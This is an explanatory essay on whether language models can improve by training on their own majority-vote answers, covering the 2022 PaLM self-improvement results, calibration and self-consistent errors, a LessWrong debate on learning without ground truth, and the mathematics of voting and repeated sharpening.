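# Learning without ground truth: can a learner improve by reinforcing its own confident answers?

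## What it means to learn from one's own answers

Self-training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model answers questions without being given the correct answers, then trains on its own answers as if they were correct. Questions are easy to collect, but to provide the correct answers, someone has to solve the problem, label the photograph or work out the structure of the protein. A model that could improve from questions alone would not need that work. People do something similar when they practise an instrument without a teacher and repeat whatever seemed to go well.

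A learner that practices on its own answers lacks ground truth, meaning the correct answer or an outside fact that settles whether an attempt succeeded. An answer key provides ground truth, and so does running a computer program to see whether it crashes. Without it, the learner usually relies on confidence instead. It treats the answers it is surest of as correct and becomes more likely to give them next time. Whether this improves its answers or only makes it more confident in them depends on how confidence and correctness are related.

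### One question, several answers

A large language model generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different tries. Researchers call one complete answer, including its working, a rollout.

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees, and tips 20% of the total. How much do they spend? One rollout adds the food up to $90, multiplies by 1.2 and gets $108. Another leaves out the appetizer, adds a 20% tip of $16 to the $80 for entrees and gets $96. A third calculates the $18 tip separately and also gets $108. A majority vote over the final answers picks $108, which becomes the pseudo-label, a model-generated answer that training will treat as correct. Real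 experiments use more rollouts, and the winning answer needs only more votes than any other answer. If 32 rollouts split 12, 11 and 9 between three answers, the answer with 12 wins.

Voting began as a way to get better answers from a model without training it. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a hard problem usually has several valid routes to its one right answer, while mistaken routes are less likely to lead to the same answer. They tested the idea on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). PaLM got 56.5% right with a single answer per question and 74.4% with a vote over 40 rollouts. Self-training relies on this 18-point gap. If the vote is right much more often than a single rollout, training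 the model to match the vote should make its single rollouts right more often.

Training can take two forms. In fine-tuning, the researchers throw away the rollout that ended at $96 and adjust the model's parameters to make the two texts ending at $108 more probable. In reinforcement learning, a rule gives each rollout a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward rollouts more probable. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses about the simplest rule possible, a reward of 1 if a rollout's final answer matches the majority answer and 0 if it doesn't. For a given majority answer, the expected reward is the probability *p* that a new rollout ends in that answer, so maximising the reward pushes *p* towards 1.

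That rule doesn't use the correct answer. If two of the three rollouts had ended at $96, the same procedure would have pushed the model towards $96. Either way, training shifts probability towards the answers the model already produces most often, which is called sharpening.

The two forms also differ in when the vote happens. Fine-tuning like that of Huang and colleagues takes the vote once, before training starts. The reinforcement-learning version repeats the vote as the model changes, so its pseudo-labels can improve or worsen with the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows each round.

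### Confident, consistent and wrong

Confidence is how strongly a learner favours an answer. One measure is agreement, the share of votes an answer receives, which in the restaurant example is two out of three, or about 67%. Another is the probability that the model assigned to the text of a rollout. The learner can also be asked to rate how sure it is, as volunteers are in psychology experiments.

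These measures can carry different information. Wang and colleagues weighted each of PaLM's votes by the probability the model had given that rollout, adjusted for length. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, no better than counting the votes equally. The model gave right and wrong solutions such similar probabilities that these hardly distinguished them, whereas agreement between rollouts did.

A learner is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) defines overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy. In its tests, confidence and accuracy had a strong positive relationship across language models, though the models tended to be overconfident on some tasks, including logical reasoning.

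A learner can be badly calibrated and still rank its answers well. If it overrates every answer by 15 percentage points, its most confident answers may still be the ones most likely to be right. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that the learner is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Ranking arguably matters more than calibration for a learner that has to choose which of its own answers to practise, because the choice depends on which answers rank highest.

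Greater ability has not solved either problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 leading models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. In the audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities ranked the outcomes with an AUROC of 0.714, which is clearly better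 than chance, but many failures were still rated above successes.

These figures are averages, which can hide the most worrying case for self-training. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for what they call self-consistent errors. They took a model's preferred answer to a question, drew 15 more samples, and counted an error as self-consistent if the preferred answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing. A majority vote over such a set is unanimous, so it returns the wrong answer with 100% confidence.

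Tan and colleagues counted these errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on questions about science and trivia. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Checking for agreement failed to detect the self-consistent errors. On the science questions, a detector based on the spread of a Llama model's answers reached an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance. These were questions of fact, where a model may have picked up a common misconception from its training text, and mistakes in multi-step arithmetic may well be more scattered. But the result shows that a model can be confidently and consistently wrong, and that making it bigger does not necessarily fix this. Wang,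 Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a bias in the underlying majority generally cannot be identified from the votes without outside supervision.

### The 2022 experiment

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2022, raised the question for language models. They gave PaLM the training questions from six standard benchmarks without the answers, and the model produced 32 rollouts for each question. The researchers took the most common answer, which they describe as "not necessarily a correct answer", kept every rollout that reached it, and discarded the rest.

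They then wrote each surviving rollout in four formats, with or without the reasoning and with or without worked examples in front, so that the model would not learn just one style of prompt. Each question could yield up to 128 training texts. They fine-tuned PaLM on all of these texts and tested it on questions it had not trained on, this time scoring its answers against the true ones.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Single answer, before → after | Majority vote, before → after |
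|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 56.5 → 73.5 | 74.4 → 82.1 |
| DROP | Reading with numerical reasoning | 70.6 → 76.2 | 78.2 → 83.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice reasoning | 85.2 → 88.3 | 88.7 → 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | Multiple-choice reasoning | 86.4 → 93.0 | 90.0 → 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | Whether one statement follows from another | 58.9 → 65.3 | 64.5 → 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | The same, harder set | 60.6 → 67.3 | 63.4 → 67.9 |

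(Figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.)

The two right-hand columns measure different things. Much of the rise in single-answer accuracy could come from the model learning to give directly the answer that a vote would have picked. On GSM8K, the trained model's single answers are 73.5% accurate, slightly below the 74.4% that voting achieved before training. Zuo and colleagues treat the accuracy of voting before training as the limit for this kind of self-training. The table does not fully support this, because on OpenBookQA and both ANLI sets the trained model's single answers are more accurate than voting was before training. Voting also improved on all six benchmarks, and a model that had only learned to copy its old majority answers would have no obvious reason to vote better on new questions.

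After PaLM was trained on all six question sets together, its single-answer accuracy also rose on six benchmarks outside the training mix. For example, it rose from 35.8% to 39.0% on AQUA, a set of algebra questions, and from 68.8% to 79.2% on an easier ANLI set. The reasoning in the rollouts mattered a good deal. When the researchers trained on final answers alone, the single-answer score on GSM8K reached only 61.6%.

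Huang and colleagues point to calibration to explain why the wrong pseudo-labels did not spoil the result. On the GSM8K training questions, the larger the majority answer's share of the vote, the more often that answer was right, so wrong majorities tended to be narrow. Narrow majorities also contribute less training text, because the method keeps only rollouts that agree with the majority. An answer with 30 votes out of 32 supplies 120 texts, while one with 8 votes supplies 32. The method therefore weighted these questions by confidence, even though it applied no confidence threshold. This protection fails when a wrong answer wins by a wide margin, and in those cases the objection to the paper applies, that practising one's confident answers may also strengthen bad habits.

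The experiment also depended on people, who wrote the questions and the worked examples that prompted the rollouts (eight examples for GSM8K). When PaLM instead made up its own training questions from ten real ones, single-answer accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.2%, compared with 73.5% when it trained on real questions. UL2, a much smaller model with 20 billion parameters, gained little, as its voting accuracy on GSM8K rose from 6.4% to 7.9%. In the conference version of the paper, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023) add that the method depends on reasoning abilities that small models may lack.

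Most important for later work, the published results cover only one round of sampling and fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues did not train the improved model on its own new answers to see whether further rounds would help. One result hints at what repetition might do. After training, voting worked best at a higher randomness setting than before, which they attributed to the model's answers having become less varied.

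### Some true labels, or none

*The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) traces self-training back to work by Scudder in 1965. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe, in which one trains a classifier on a small set of examples with true labels, lets it label a large unlabelled set, keeps the labels it is most confident of (the pseudo-labels), and retrains on both sets together, repeating until there is nothing left to label. Each round of training minimises the average error on the true labels plus a weight times the average error on the pseudo-labels. The true labels stay in the sum throughout, so a model is penalised for drifting away from them. Mistaken pseudo-labels can still lead to further mistakes, which Amini and colleagues call a snowball effect. The recipe can still work very well. In *Self-training with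 Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) used a model trained on labelled photographs to label 300 million more, trained a larger model on the combination, and reached 88.4% on a standard image-recognition test, a record at the time.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, used a version of the same recipe. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, first trained a network on experimentally determined structures. They used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences whose shapes it had not been given, and kept only the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the experimental structures, and hid parts of the input so that it could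 not easily reproduce the earlier predictions. This procedure improved accuracy considerably.

That process used ground truth at more than one point. A quarter of the final network's training examples were real structures. The network also learned to estimate its own accuracy by having its predictions compared with real structures during training. On 10,795 protein chains it had not trained on, those estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with its true accuracy.

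Without true labels, only the second half of the sum that Amini and colleagues describe remains, which is the error measured against the model's own pseudo-labels. PaLM was fine-tuned this way. Its confidence was a count of votes that had never been corrected against an answer key, and nothing in the training objective counteracted a wrong pseudo-label.

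## The objection, the reply, and the child with the blocks

Readers of the 2022 paper soon asked what would stop such a model from practising its own mistakes. On 2 October 2022, when the paper was about a week old and still anonymous, Evan R. Murphy linked to it on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The first commenter was not surprised that the method worked, and wrote that people often get better at a skill by practising without a teacher or ground truth. But the commenter added that people who can't judge their own attempts often fall into self-reinforcing and mostly useless patterns, and gave physics cranks and paranormal studies as examples.

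Huang and colleagues had themselves compared the method to the way a person learns by thinking about a question several times, settling on an answer and then memorising their own solution. They also cited metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, as the ability that lets people refine their reasoning without outside input.

A second commenter doubted the comparison because the vast majority of human learning seemed to come with a ground truth that reinforces good habits. Self-training looked more like letting an elementary school child teach themselves mathematics by practising whatever skills they felt confident in, correct or not. The child might neglect the skills that most needed work and even strengthen bad ones. The commenter granted that the child's skills were probably on the right track, or the child would not feel confident in them, and wondered whether the analogy was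 faulty.

The reply was that a learner needs a "minimum degree of competence in the domain" before its own judgement can separate good attempts from bad. Some domains are simple enough for children to judge their own attempts. A child can learn to stack blocks by trial and error because failure is obvious, even though people probably have no inborn reward for stacking things correctly. Mathematics is much more complex, but mathematicians can get a reliable signal by formally verifying their proofs.

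The exchange contains three claims that can be tested separately:

- Amplification: practising favoured answers strengthens them whether they are right or wrong.
- Threshold: above some minimum level of competence, this practice does more good than harm.
- Visibility: where the learner can see failure, that minimum is lower.

### Strengthening right and wrong answers alike

A child who adds fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms will get 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, when the correct answer is 5/6. Practicing this method will make the child faster and more confident but won't correct the answer.

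Such errors can get worse while average scores rise. Suppose a learner has two possible answers to each of 100 questions and gives its favourite 60% of the time. Each round of practice squares the odds in favour of that answer, so its probability rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If the favourite is right on 70 of the questions, average accuracy rises from 54% to 68%. On the other 30, the chance of a correct answer falls from 40% to 4%.

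PaLM's higher scores are therefore compatible with the objection. But the simple learner's favourite answers never change, so a vote over its answers would be right on 70 questions both before and after practice. PaLM's votes improved, even on questions it had not practised. Practice on easier problems may have strengthened a habit, such as including every item on the bill, that corrected mistakes on new ones.

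Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested that training on majority answers makes an inconsistent model more consistent, which should also make its picture of the world more accurate if that picture was roughly right to begin with. This explanation depends heavily on that condition, since a crank's theory can also become more consistent over the years without becoming truer.

To test the amplification claim, researchers need to separate the practised questions where the learner's favourite answer was right at the start from those where it was wrong. The claim would fail if right answers usually became more likely even where the learner had initially favoured a wrong one. An average score can't show this, because it mixes the two groups.

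The worry about neglected skills is separate. Weighting by votes limited the damage from PaLM's wrong pseudo-labels, but it also gave the model the least practice on the questions where it was least sure.

### Competence at what?

Practice helps the simple learner when its favourite is right on more than half of the questions and harms it when the favourite is right on fewer. If the favourite were right on only 30 of the 100 questions, the same three rounds of practice would lower the learner's average accuracy from 46% to about 32%. Real learners choose among more than two answers, and practice on one question affects others, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold for them.

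It is also unclear whether the threshold refers to the ability to produce a good attempt or the ability to recognise one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes most people a while, but checking that 89 × 97 works takes one multiplication. Someone who can't find the factors can still reject wrong answers, and so could learn by checking their own guesses.

Language models may have a similar advantage. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* starts from the observation that models are often better at verifying the quality of a response than at generating a correct one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes tasks as having a positive generation-verification gap when their solutions are hard to generate but relatively easy to verify, and gives mathematics, games and goal-based tasks as examples. For a particular model, the gap is how much it gains when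 it uses its own judgement to select or reweight its outputs. But in comparisons of several open and commercial models, the models were not consistently better at choosing among answers they had already generated than at generating an answer in the first place.

Majority voting counts answers without checking the solutions, so it makes no direct use of the ability to recognise a good answer. PaLM never judged a finished solution. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* also uses agreement between a model's answers as its reward, even though it starts from the premise that mathematical solutions are easier to verify than to generate.

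The reply on LessWrong was about a learner's judgement of its own attempts, while voting depends on how often the right answer is the most common one. A model could pass one of these thresholds and fail the other. For example, it might notice most of its mistakes when it rereads its work but still make the same mistake in 20 of 32 rollouts.

The threshold claim also becomes circular if "enough competence" means whatever amount turned out to be enough. A fair test would measure a specific ability chosen in advance, such as single-answer accuracy or skill at picking out correct solutions, and see whether its level before training predicts which learners improve. If learners with little of that ability gained as much and as often as learners with a lot of it, that would count against the claim. UL2 gained little compared with PaLM, which fits a threshold, but the two models differ in many ways,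 so comparing them can't establish one.

A learner's judgement may limit how far it can improve as well as whether it can start. A few months before the exchange, in *Bootstrapping Language Models*, the LessWrong user harsimony (2022) considered a model that writes short stories and trains on those that pass a filter. Performance should rise until the filter can no longer distinguish the model's stories from one another. If people do the filtering, progress stops when they can't tell very good stories from even better ones. A learner that filters its own work would be limited in the same way by its own judgement.

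### What the tower adds

When a tower falls, the child learns that the attempt failed, however confident they were. Gravity provides this external correction, meaning information about success that comes from outside the learner. Teachers and answer keys provide it too.

The example of the blocks shows how a child can learn without a teacher, but not that confidence alone is enough. To learn that way, the child would have to look away before letting go of each block, then practise whichever placements had felt most secure. The person who gave the example was defending self-judgement, but chose a task with the kind of ground truth that the objector thought most human learning had. By contrast, *Self-Improvement in Language Models* points out that a model cannot create information it does not already contain by evaluating its own outputs.

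The child needs very little skill to use the information from a fall. Noticing that the blocks are on the floor is a third ability, separate from building a good tower and recognising one, and it takes no understanding of balance. The child does need a goal, since the same crash is a success for one who likes knocking towers down. If the goal is a standing tower, the fall is an outcome in the world that the child can identify as a failure without being told.

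A child who notices a tower fall learns only that something went wrong, and may blame the wrong block. To recognise a badly built tower, the child would have to see that the third block was too far out before anything fell. Once every tower stands, the child also stops getting new information about what fails until they build a higher one.

*Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* describes a machine counterpart. A language model wrote programming problems and solutions, and a Python interpreter (the software that runs Python code) filtered them for correctness. The model improved after fine-tuning on the verified solutions. PaLM also wrote its own exercises in one experiment, but there a vote determined which solutions to keep.

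If the mathematicians in the LessWrong reply check a proof by rereading it for gaps, they have to recognise a good argument, which takes years of training. If they use a proof-checking program instead, they only have to notice whether it accepts the proof.

| Learner | What decides whether an attempt counts as good | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Child stacking blocks | Whether the tower stands | Outside the learner |
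| Schoolchild practising sums alone | How sure the child feels | The learner |
| PaLM in the 2022 experiment | Which answer wins the vote over 32 rollouts | The learner |
| Model practising programming problems | Whether the solution passes in Python | Outside the learner |
| Mathematician rereading a proof | Whether each step looks sound | The learner |
| Mathematician using a proof checker | Whether the program accepts the proof | Outside the learner |

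Physics cranks lack this kind of outside verdict. Someone who works alone on a theory of everything may never derive a prediction that an experiment could contradict, so the theory never visibly fails. Other people may not be much help either, because recognising a good theory is hard even for an outsider with no stake in it. In Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy*, the writer describes getting such theories in the mail and wondering how to be sure that a particular correspondent was not a genius.

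A learner that can see when it fails probably needs less competence to improve, but it still needs some. A child whose towers always fall learns that every attempt was bad but has no success to repeat. Likewise, a model that never writes a working program has nothing to train on once the interpreter has filtered out the failures. The learner still has to succeed occasionally, even if only by luck, but it no longer has to identify the good attempts in advance.

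Comparing blocks with algebra would be a poor test of the visibility claim, because blocks are also easier. A better experiment would give learners of the same low ability the same task and let only half of them see the outcome. The claim would be doubtful if the learners who couldn't see the outcome improved just as much, or if seeing it didn't lower the level of competence learners needed before they began to improve.

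### What the comparison with people can establish

The first commenter also took the 2022 result as a sign that language models and people learn in similar ways, reasoning that both can improve themselves this way. But this assumes that people improve by practising confident answers without correction, which the second commenter disputed.

Rothschild (2026) discusses such comparisons in *The New Associationism*, a philosophy paper on what AI suggests about human learning. AI systems train on far more data than any person encounters, use learning algorithms with no known biological implementation, and fail in ways that people do not. Rothschild still considers them a natural provisional model, because nobody has a well-developed theory of the mechanisms of human learning. Whether they are a good model is an empirical question, and the comparison is informative only if the two kinds of learner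 share the relevant features.

The source of the correction matters for self-training. Rothschild argues that it doesn't have to be a person who labels examples, as long as training data of some kind supply a target against which the learner can evaluate and correct its guesses. A falling tower can supply such a target. A majority vote also supplies one, but it is made from the guesses it is supposed to correct. Rothschild adds that almost any learning problem can have an evaluative signal in a trivial sense, but that the signal has to be precise and tractable enough to drive learning.

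Rothschild quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who holds that learning from labelled examples does not happen in nature: "Squirrels don't go to school." The same distinction shows why this is compatible with the view that most learning comes with a ground truth. A squirrel that misjudges a jump finds out without a label, because it misses the branch.

The blocks example shows that visible failure can replace a teacher for one kind of learner, which gives researchers a reason to look for equivalents in model training. It doesn't show where the threshold lies for a language model, or whether a model's confidence is as reliable as a child's. The schoolchild in the objection has had a few years of lessons, whereas PaLM had trained on a vast amount of human writing before the first vote among its answers, and had picked up both correct methods and common misconceptions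 from it.

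## Mathematical results: when self-labelling must help or harm

For simple learners, mathematicians can calculate exactly when practising favourite answers helps and when it harms. These calculations support the claim that practice strengthens right and wrong favourites alike, and they make the idea of a minimum competence precise. They also show that whether practice helps or harms usually depends on facts about the correct answers that a learner without labels cannot check.

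### A question with two possible answers

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question, and each rollout is right with probability ρ, independently of the others. The underlying majority is the answer that would win a vote over unlimited rollouts, which is the right answer if ρ is above ½ and the wrong answer if ρ is below ½. A vote over a limited number of rollouts usually picks the underlying majority but sometimes misses it by chance.

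In their 2026 analysis of majority-vote pseudo-labels, Wang and colleagues use this distinction to split the error of a vote into two parts. Let B be 0 if the underlying majority is right and 1 if it is wrong. Let V be the probability that a vote over m rollouts misses the underlying majority. The probability U that the pseudo-label is wrong is then

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

When the underlying majority is right, U equals V, so only bad luck in the sampling can produce a wrong label. When the underlying majority is wrong, U equals 1 − V, and only good luck can produce a right one. Extra votes remove both kinds of luck. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, Wang and colleagues show that

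V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

| Votes | Vote is right, if ρ = 0.6 | Vote is right, if ρ = 0.4 | Upper limit on V from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 94% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 90% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 61% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 13% |

The formula gives a loose upper limit for small votes. With 25 rollouts, it puts the chance of missing the underlying majority at no more than 61%, while the true chance is 15%. But the limit falls exponentially as rollouts are added, so a few hundred more make a miss very unlikely. This makes voting harmful for the model with ρ = 0.4. A single rollout is right 40% of the time, but the majority vote is right only 15% of the time with 25 rollouts, and 2% with a larger vote.

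The last column is the same for both models because the formula depends only on how far ρ is from ½. This symmetry explains why more votes cannot reveal a wrong majority. A model with ρ = 0.6 on a question whose answer is yes will answer yes 60% of the time, and so will a model with ρ = 0.4 on a question whose answer is no. A thousand votes from each would measure that 60% quite precisely, but the two sets of votes would still look alike.

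The same limit applies to a whole set of questions. The learner described earlier gives its favourite answer 60% of the time and has the right favourite on 70 questions out of 100. Its single answers are right 54% of the time, pseudo-labels from 25 votes 64% of the time, and those from 101 votes 69%. More votes bring the figure closer to 70% but never past it. Wang and colleagues extend this to the model trained on the labels. Their upper bound on its error includes a term for sampling luck, which more votes reduce, and a term for learning from a finite set of examples, which more questions reduce. It also includes the share of questions with a wrong underlying majority, which neither more votes nor more questions reduce. A trained model may do better than the bound guarantees, but the guarantee cannot improve beyond a certain point without better majorities.

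Their training method therefore deals only with sampling luck, by making more cautious updates on questions where the vote was narrow and another sample might have produced a different winner. They state that the winning share measures how stable a label is, not whether it is correct.

It is safe to assume that the rollouts are independent, since each is a fresh draw from the same model. The conclusion that voting helps depends on ρ being above ½, which nobody can establish for a particular question without knowing its answer.

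### Many possible answers

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct answer can win a vote with less than 50% of the rollouts. Suppose the correct answer has a 30% share of the rollouts, and 14 different mistakes have 5% each. The correct answer leads by 25 percentage points, and a large enough vote will almost certainly pick it. Now suppose one mistake has a 35% share, the correct answer still has 30%, and seven other mistakes have 5% each. A single rollout is as accurate as before, but a large enough vote will almost certainly pick the most common mistake.

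This is a version of Condorcet's jury theorem. In its classic form, a majority of independent voters who are each right more than half the time becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) includes the version for several options, where the correct option wins in the limit if its share is larger than every rival's, and loses if any rival's share is larger. Voting can therefore give the right answer nearly every time even if a model is right only 10% of the time, provided its mistakes are scattered widely enough. It can also nearly always give the wrong answer when a model is right 45% of the time, if the model makes the same mistake the other 55% of the time.

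Even with only three votes, voting can affect two equally accurate learners differently, depending on how their wrong answers are spread. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) gives an example with three options, where a single answer is correct 40% of the time. If all the wrong answers fall on one option, taking three votes lowers accuracy to 35%. If they are split evenly between two options, and three-way ties are broken at random, it raises accuracy to 42%.

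The number of votes needed depends on the most common answer's lead over the runner-up. According to a bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), K votes pick the most common answer with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)·exp(−Kγ²/2), where A is the number of possible answers and γ is that lead. In the example with scattered mistakes, 200 votes are enough for a 97% guarantee. In the example where a mistake leads by 5 points, the same guarantee takes about 4,500. Fewer would be enough in practice, but with only 32 rollouts, the correct answer would still beat the more popular mistake about a third of the time.

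How often a wrong answer outvotes a correct one depends on the model and the questions. In the experiments in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), on 6.6% of problems the model produced the correct answer at least once but a wrong answer won the vote.

For a learner that relies on voting, minimum competence means that the correct answer is more common than any single mistake, which accuracy alone does not measure. Majority voting assumes that models usually meet this condition because correct routes converge on the same answer while mistakes scatter. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted are cases where models do not meet it. A learner can estimate from the votes how far ahead the leading answer is, and so whether more votes would change the result, but it cannot tell whether that answer is correct or a common mistake.

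### What happens when the vote is repeated

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse repeated rounds of voting and training in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They start from a common reinforcement learning objective, in which training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving the model's probabilities away from where they were. β sets the size of the penalty.

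Let p be the current probability that a rollout ends in the majority answer, and q the new probability after training. Under the majority-vote reward, the expected reward is q. The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model changes only how much probability goes to the majority answer, the quantity to maximise is

q − β[q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

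The maximum is where the slope is zero, and solving for that point gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β

So a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). In terms of probabilities,

q = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, three updates raise an answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. If that answer is wrong and the correct answer starts at 0.35, the same updates reduce the correct answer's probability to 0.04.

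He and colleagues state a theorem about what happens if this continues. They assume that in every round the majority answer stays the same and its probability p rises. They conclude that p converges to 1, with the gap between them multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, or about 0.37 when β = 1. In the limit, the model gives only the original majority answer, but its working still varies because the texts that lead to that answer keep their relative probabilities.

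The stated rate holds only for full updates, and only when p is close to 1. In the example that starts at 0.40, the first round multiplies the gap by 0.59, the second by 0.47 and the third by 0.41, and this factor approaches 0.37 as p nears 1. Real training usually takes one small step towards the full update before voting again. If each step covered a tenth of the distance, the gap would eventually close by about 6% per round, compared with 63% for full updates.

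The second assumption is also too weak for the conclusion. Suppose p goes from 0.40 to 0.50, then 0.55, then 0.575, with each rise half the size of the last. Then p rises in every round but never passes 0.60. The proof in the paper's appendix replaces this assumption with a stronger one, that every real update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update. This rules out the counterexample, in which that fraction shrinks to zero.

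One inequality in the proof is reversed because it treats the shrinkage near the limit, where the gap closes fastest, as the slowest case. This is easy to repair because p never falls below its starting value, so the gap shrinks in every round by at least the factor calculated at the start and must go to zero. The limit is therefore correct under the stronger assumption.

He and colleagues tested the pattern by training a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. On each problem, the leading answer's share of the vote started between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and was between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50. This fits the theorem, but training on only four problems, each in isolation and with such large votes, is a favourable test. In their longer runs on many problems, accuracy rose and later collapsed.

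With fewer rollouts, the majority may change from one round to the next. In the earlier example, the mistake has a 35% share and the correct answer has 30%. If the correct answer happens to win the first vote of 32, a full update with β = 1 raises its share to 54% and cuts the mistake's to 23%. An unlucky vote can likewise cost a correct answer its narrow lead. Smaller updates reduce the effect of each vote, but chance still affects close races.

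A large early lead removes most of this chance. *SIMIT* (2026), which presents a self-training method for models that handle images and text, calculates the effect for a single question practised alone. If an answer starts with at least 75% of the probability and each round uses 32 rollouts, it has at least a 98% chance of staying the favourite for ten rounds. Voting alone is therefore very unlikely to correct a confident mistake.

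The drift towards certainty also depends on which model the penalty is measured from. In the theorem, each round measures it from the previous round's model, so the model can move a little further every time. If every round measured it from the original model, the answer that started at 0.40 would settle at 0.64 with β = 1, however long training went on. With a weaker penalty, such as β = 0.2, it would settle at 0.99. Measuring from the original model limits the harm from a wrong favourite and the benefit from a right one equally.

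Without labels, a learner can measure whether its majority answer changes and whether that answer's share keeps rising. It can therefore predict that it will become certain of an answer, but not whether that answer will be correct.

### The answer a model favours but rarely gives

Voting requires the leading answer to appear often enough to be counted. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* instead formally analyses sharpening in the case where the model's most probable response may be hard to find. A response here is a whole rollout, not just its final answer, and the self-reward is the logarithm of the probability that the original model assigns to it.

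A language model can fail to produce its own most probable response because it writes piece by piece, and the most probable opening need not lead to the most probable whole. Suppose a response starts with word A 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each complete text has a probability of 20%. The other 40% of the time, it starts with word B and always continues the same way. A model that always takes the most likely next word starts with A and misses the most probable text, which starts with B. Finding the most probable text can be computationally very hard in the worst case, but computing the probability of an existing text is easy.

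This allows a model to improve without any new information. The model can already score responses but can't easily produce the one it scores highest, and training makes that response easier to produce. The paper defines a sharpened model as one that puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the original model's highest-scoring response, for all but a fraction ε of questions. Once that response has more than half the probability, choosing the most likely next token at every step is guaranteed to produce it.

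One way to train a model to give its most probable response, or top response, is to sample many responses to each question, keep the one with the highest probability under the original model, and fine-tune on those. The number of samples needed depends on how rare the top responses are. If a top response has a probability of 1 in 100, it takes about 460 samples to have a 99% chance of seeing it. The paper measures rarity with a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of 1 divided by the top response's probability. If that probability is 1/10 on half of the questions and 1/1,000 on the other half, the coefficient is 505, and the second half contributes 500 of it.

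The paper proves that if a method only samples responses from the original model and observes their probabilities, the minimum number of samples it needs in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. Halving the permitted share of failures, ε, roughly quadruples that minimum. Fine-tuning on the likeliest samples comes close to it, as long as the model is flexible enough to imitate the selected responses. Two variants can succeed with fewer samples. One decides as it goes how many samples each question needs, and the other uses reinforcement learning to explore responses that the original model would seldom produce.

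The ideal result of reinforcement learning with this self-reward raises each response's original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1, this squares the odds between any two responses, the same rule the simple learner with 100 questions followed. Squaring the odds changes close calls less than a majority-vote reward does. If there are two possible responses and the favourite has a 51% share, squaring raises that share only to 52%, while a full update with a majority-vote reward and the same β raises it to 74%. If narrow leads are less reliable, as they were for PaLM, squaring does less damage than the majority-vote reward on the questions where the model is most likely to be wrong.

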